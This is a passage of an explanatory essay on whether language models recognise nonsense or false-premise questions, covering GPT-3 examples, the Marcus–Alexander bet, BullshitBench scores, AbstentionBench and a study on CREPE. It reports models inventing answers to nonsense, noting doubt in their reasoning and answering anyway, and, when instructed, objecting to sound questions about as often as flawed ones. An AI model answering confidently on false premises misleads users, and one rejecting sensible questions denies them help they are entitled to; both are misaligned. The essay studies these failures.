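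The base-rate argument still has some force either way. A network that fully understood the question would hardly need the warning to notice that Egypt cannot be transported across the Golden Gate Bridge, but it would still need a reason to say so in a quiz.

### When a failure counts

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does when someone tests it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to AI. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare for longer, as if surprised, when an object in a puppet show floats without support. So they do know about gravity, and may drop their toys because they can't control their hands well.

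Limiting the possible answers can also hide competence. Some image-recognition programs must pick a label from a fixed list and can't answer "none of these", so they give patterns of visual noise absurd-looking labels such as "crossword puzzle". When Firestone and a colleague gave people the same images and a short list of labels, people chose the program's label more often than chance. GPT-3 in a quiz is in a somewhat similar position, though it could always have objected and was just unlikely to, whereas the image programs can't object at all.

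Some failures do show that competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't start talking, but that may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. So researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, Firestone thinks it safer to conclude from this failure that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. rictic's prompt played roughly the same role for GPT-3 as sign language did for Nim, by removing an obstacle that might have hidden its competence. If GPT-3 had still supplied dates for Egypt's journeys with that prompt, Hofstadter would have had a much stronger case.

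A fair comparison also needs people and models to get the same help. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, describe a case in which this changed the result. Researchers had found that people beat language models at matching subjects and verbs across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Hofstadter and Bender report no human comparison. A useful one would give people Hofstadter and Bender's questions as a written quiz, with a blank after each, and count how many people fill in a number.

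### When a success counts

Sabeti's principle was that one working prompt proves an ability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin, rejects even a stricter version, on which the model must succeed reliably under some set of conditions. In its example, a man called Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but he does it by separating vases in good condition from vases in bad condition, which works only because the forgeries in this collection happen to be the damaged ones. Kevin succeeds reliably but still can't detect forgeries. Davis suspected that GPT-3 was similarly picking out unusual questions rather than nonsensical ones.

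Their own proposal is that a model can do something if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". A model counts as trying to add two numbers if adding explains its output better than any other task does, so trying doesn't require a will. One can check this by changing the input. The answer should change if 23 + 34 becomes 24 + 34, but not if "what is" becomes "what is the sum of".

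GPT-3's results on this check are mixed. It correctly gave different verdicts on Sabeti's questions about a foot's eyes and a chicken's eyes, but it also gave different verdicts on his two questions about learning the piano, which were both sensible.

Harding and Sharadin's account partly supports rictic. They think worked examples in a prompt serve partly to get a model to try one task instead of another, and rictic's instructions plausibly did the same. On their account, GPT-3's bad answers to Hofstadter and Bender are no evidence against an ability it wasn't trying to use. But they also distinguish a model's general abilities from what it can do in the setting where people use it. A model behind a perfect content filter, for example, has the general ability to write hate speech but can't do so in that product. Similarly, GPT-3 might have had the general ability to reject nonsense but been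 unable to do so for someone who typed a bare question into the playground.

Their check also can't distinguish two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. Their example is genuine understanding and sensitivity to which words occur together. Hofstadter could therefore accept a perfect score and still deny that GPT-3 has concepts. Millière and Rathkopf would object if his only reason were that GPT-3 works differently from a person. They judge a method by whether it is general. Flagging mismatched words isn't general, because it goes wrong on sensible questions such as the one about muses and planets.

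### A test that could separate the explanations

To answer Davis, a tester would need pairs of questions that are about equally unusual, one sensible and one nonsensical. His questions about Amos's mother and Amos's lobster come close, but the lobster question is much odder. The set should also include nonsense that sounds ordinary, such as the question about when the Madagascar tunnel opened. If GPT-3 was sorting questions by how odd they sound, it would accept the tunnel question and reject the tomato question.

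It might be simpler to compare the probabilities a model gives to sentences than to ask it for a verdict. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study of grammar in which models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked which sentence was better English. Answering a question about sentences is an extra task, and a model can fail at it while still being sensitive to the grammar. Comparing probabilities would also require matched pairs for nonsense, and it would work less well there because a low probability may only mean that a statement is unusual.

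A tester would need several prompts to separate the effect of warning GPT-3 about nonsense from the effect of permitting it to object. One prompt could tell GPT-3 that almost every question is sensible, but that it should reply "yo be real" to any nonsense. Another could tell it that a third of the questions are nonsense, without suggesting a reply. The tester would also vary the actual share of nonsense questions, ask each question in a new text, and count both the nonsense questions GPT-3 rejects and the sensible ones it rejects by mistake. If a prompt only made GPT-3 more likely to object, both counts would rise.

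The prompt that calls nonsense rare is the most informative of these. If GPT-3 went back to giving dates for Egypt's journeys, that would suggest it had relied on weak clues that were enough only when the prompt implied nonsense was common. If it still caught the nonsense without flagging odd but sensible questions, it had probably only needed a prompt that let it object.

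## Do later models catch nonsense without being told to?

In June 2022, the month of Hofstadter's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander and the AI critic Gary Marcus were arguing about what happens to failures like GPT-3's when a better model comes out. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander took prompts that earlier models had failed, which Marcus had collected alone or with Ernest Davis, and gave them to a newer version of GPT-3. By his scoring, it passed five to seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. In a story about someone who drinks cranberry juice with a spoonful of grape juice in it, the original GPT-3 had the drinker die, while the newer version had the drinker take a sip to see if the grape juice had ruined the taste. Alexander concluded that the next model fixes each of these failures within a year or two.

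Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), agreed that particular examples get fixed but argued that the underlying problem, the lack of any model of the world, remains. He offered to bet that he and Davis could break GPT-4 within a day of getting unrestricted access. Davis also pointed out that Alexander had retested only the questions the old model got wrong, so he couldn't tell whether the new model had become worse at others. Even a model that answers at random will seem to improve when retested only on its past mistakes.

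Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* (2022), because he also expected them to find plenty of failures. He gave a 66% chance that some language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning before 2030. Both men expected later models to answer the old questions correctly and people to find new ones that the models failed, but they disagreed about whether the new ones would ever run out. Neither was writing about nonsense questions, but the same forecasts can be made about them. Testing those forecasts requires new nonsense questions and a model that hasn't been told to expect them.

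### ChatGPT and the original questions

The first report about a later model covered the original nonsense questions. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a commenter under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* wrote that it "solves all of these questions" without rictic's prompt. The comment links to a Twitter post but includes no transcript or count.

If the report is accurate, it supports rictic's view. OpenAI had built ChatGPT from the same family of models, with further training on people's ratings of its answers. This training seems unlikely to have taught the model what a galaxy is. More plausibly, it made objecting to a question a normal response for the model, as rictic's prompt had done for a single session.

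Davis's complaint applies here too, since Hofstadter and Bender printed questions that GPT-3 had already failed. A later model might do better on a few of them by chance, but it is unlikely to do better on all nine that way. The questions had also been online for almost six months, and Marcus had raised the possibility that published examples end up in training data. Another commenter pointed out that ChatGPT still often made things up.

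### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev wrote new questions for BullshitBench, a test of whether models object to nonsense when nothing in the prompt warns them about it. He publishes the current version on GitHub as petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* (2026). It has 100 questions, with 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. He made them with 13 techniques, such as inventing a plausible framework or applying a real mechanism where it can't work. One legal question relies on a board resolution's "Fiduciary Intensity", which is not a legal concept.

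These questions are much harder to recognize as nonsense than Hofstadter and Bender's. A child can tell that Egypt doesn't cross bridges, but many adults would assume that lawyers measure fiduciary intensity. A model that treats the term as real may just not know enough law, so its failure is weaker evidence of missing concepts than GPT-3's answer giving a date for Egypt's crossing.

Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) grade every response. A response gets 2 points for clear pushback (rejecting the premise), 1 for a partial challenge (raising problems but still working with the premise), and 0 for accepting the nonsense. The final score is the average of the three grades. According to a write-up by Arena, which runs public rankings of AI models, the graders agree about 80% of the time.

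The table gives some of Arena's results, together with the result for GPT-5.5 chat that petergpt added on 7 May 2026.

| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent beta) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 chat | OpenAI | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
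| ERNIE 4.5 | Baidu | 4% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

Arena also says that Claude models take the top 11 places, with scores as low as 74%, but that can't be right if Qwen scored 78%. None of these figures covers models released since May 2026.

Claude's 91% shows that a program that writes by continuing text can object to new nonsense in technical subjects without a hint. That is evidence against taking GPT-3's answers as a sign of what language models can't do. But other results support Marcus and Davis's forecast fairly well. Nearly four years after they made it, GPT-5.5 chat accepted 27 of the 100 questions outright. It did worse on the 55 general questions in Gostev's first version, accepting 27 and clearly rejecting only eight.

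### What counts as catching nonsense

GPT-5.5 chat's other 39 responses were partial challenges. If the question is whether users get a clear warning, the relevant figure is 34. But Hofstadter and rictic disagreed about whether the model can tell that something is wrong, and for that question the partial challenges should count too, which makes 73.

Even that may be too low. An unsigned critique from early 2026, *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, reanalysed 8,000 of the published responses and found that about 6% of those graded as accepting the nonsense contained explicit signs that the model had noticed it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, replied that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then defined it anyway and built a scoring system around it. All three judges gave this 0. The critique argues that the test confuses noticing nonsense with refusing to go along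 with it, but concedes that the grading is defensible for safety, because a user who gets a scoring system will probably use it. The 6% is a rough figure, since it comes from a search for telltale phrases, and it is too small to change the ranking much.

A bigger gap is that all 100 questions are nonsense, as Hofstadter and Bender's were meant to be. The test therefore can't show how often a model calls a sensible question nonsense, and a program that replied "that makes no sense" to everything would get full marks.

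Users wouldn't accept a model that rejected 90% of their questions, so blanket refusal can't explain Claude's score. But Claude could be earning some of that score by distrusting any unfamiliar combination of technical terms, in which case it would also reject a researcher's new but sensible idea. A commenter under *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense* suspected GPT-3 of something similar, and BullshitBench can't rule it out for Claude.

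Bias in the judges is a less serious concern. The critique found that GPT-5.2 graded OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher on the 0-to-2 scale than the other two judges did. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other judges did, so bias toward its own developer's models doesn't explain Anthropic's lead.

### Size, training and longer reasoning

Alexander's post is titled *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, and larger models do tend to score higher on BullshitBench, but Arena reports big exceptions. Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion weights, scored 78%, while DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion, scored 13%.

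The developer matters more. Anthropic's score rose from 43% with Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's rose from 12% with GPT-4o to 48% with GPT-5.4. Google's rose from 15% to 48%, then fell to 37% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arena infers that catching nonsense depends on specific training choices, which seems right. Alexander's forecast that later models would improve has held up better than his explanation for it. We can't tell from the scores whether Anthropic's training made its models better at recognizing nonsense or more willing to object to nonsense they already recognized.

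Arena found that reasoning at length before answering did not reliably help models catch nonsense, and several families of models did worse with it. Arena suggests that training rewards models for solving whatever problem they get, so the extra reasoning goes into building an answer. The critique compared 25 pairs, each one model at two levels of reasoning. More reasoning helped in eight pairs, hurt in 11 and made no significant difference in six. Most changes were small. On average, Anthropic's models gained 0.04 points and OpenAI's lost 0.09, though Moonshot's Kimi models lost 0.27.

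According to the critique, much of this is due to the grading. Reasoning makes most models write longer responses, and the judges mark a response down when the answer outweighs the objection. But the correlation between the change in length and the change in score was only −0.38, so length accounts for about 14% of the variation. One of the critique's own examples also counts against it. Gemini 3 Pro flatly rejected a legal question without reasoning, but with reasoning it called the same question "magnificent" and offered to put together an answer from theories of cognition and signalling. The critique cites the second response as a sign of deeper understanding, but the judges gave it 0, which seems justified.

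### A prompt like rictic's on a larger scale

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models with something close to rictic's prompt on many more questions. It combines 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that have no definite answer because the premise is false, a key detail is missing, nobody knows, or the answer depends on opinion. The datasets also contain answerable questions, so wrongly flagging one of those counts as an error. The models include GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, all of them now old.

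The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Abstaining includes expressing doubt or pointing out what is wrong with the question. Precision is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. With no special prompt, precision was generally high, but recall varied from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical ones. Increasing Llama's size from 8 billion to 405 billion weights barely changed its recall, which is further evidence that making models larger doesn't fix the problem.

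Kirichenko and colleagues then added a system prompt, an instruction that the developer places before the conversation. It described the kinds of question the model should abstain on and encouraged it to do so. Recall rose for both ordinary and reasoning models, and precision did not fall significantly.

This is good evidence for rictic's side. If the prompt had only made the models more likely to abstain, precision would have dropped. It held up, so the models must already have had some unused way of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix what they consider a basic inability to reason about uncertainty, but this experiment gives little support for that doubt. A better reason for caution is that unanswerable questions are far more common in these datasets than in ordinary use, which raises precision for the base-rate reasons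 given earlier.

The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The additional training improved accuracy but reduced abstention by 24% on average. When the researchers removed everything but the final question from math problems, the reasoning models often invented the missing information.

The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer. That looks like noticing a problem and answering anyway, as rictic's defenders said GPT-3 might be doing. The evidence is weak, because one of these models had learned to write "Wait" and question itself routinely, and counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions lowered precision. Reasoning models also did not always do worse. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises, the kind closest to Hofstadter and Bender's.

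### False premises in real questions

The least encouraging results for rictic come from Wagner (2026). *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* measures how well various signals separate questions that deserve an answer from questions that don't, using five models with 2 to 14 billion weights from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. A signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random pair, one question of each kind, in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

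On an older test called SelfAware, a simple classifier scores 0.87 using only which words a question contains. The unanswerable questions come from different sources than the answerable ones and use different vocabulary, so a model could do well with the shallow tricks that worried rictic's critic.

Wagner therefore turned to CREPE, a collection of real questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false presupposition. Sound and unsound questions come from the same forum and period, and the word classifier falls to 0.59. The models' confidence in their own answers, measured by the probabilities of the words, scored between 0.49 and 0.58, so they answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43, worse than guessing, for the fifth.

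Wagner then told two of the models to point out any false assumption briefly instead of answering, an instruction much like rictic's. The test used 120 questions of each kind.

| Model and prompt | False premises contested | Sound premises contested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no instruction | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instruction | 74% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no instruction | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, with instruction | 76% | 78% |

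The instruction looks like a success only if the sound questions are ignored, because Llama objected to more than half of those too, in one case insisting that Neosporin, an antibiotic ointment, is not an antibiotic. If a quarter of questions have false premises, as in CREPE, only about 30% of Llama's objections would be to questions with false premises, barely better than the 25% expected from objecting at random. Qwen did no better than random. The instruction changed how often these two models objected but did very little to help them pick out the questions with false premises, which is what rictic's critics suspected of GPT-3.

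The models contained more information than their answers showed. Wagner trained simple classifiers on the numbers each network computes while reading a question, and these scored between 0.69 and 0.78 on CREPE. When one of the classifiers selected which questions Llama should challenge, Llama challenged 42% of the false premises and only 14% of the sound ones. So part of the failure was that the models did not use information they already had to raise an objection, and rictic's defenders were right about that part. The rest looks like missing information, since even the best classifier put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order.

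That ignorance is more ordinary than the kind Hofstadter had in mind. The people who asked these questions on Reddit hadn't noticed the false premises either, and spotting one often requires knowing a specific fact about medicine or traffic law. This may also be why the instruction worked so much worse here than the system prompt in *AbstentionBench*. Many of the questions Kirichenko and colleagues used can be recognized as unanswerable from their text alone, for example because a number is missing, and in some of their datasets differences in vocabulary may also have helped.
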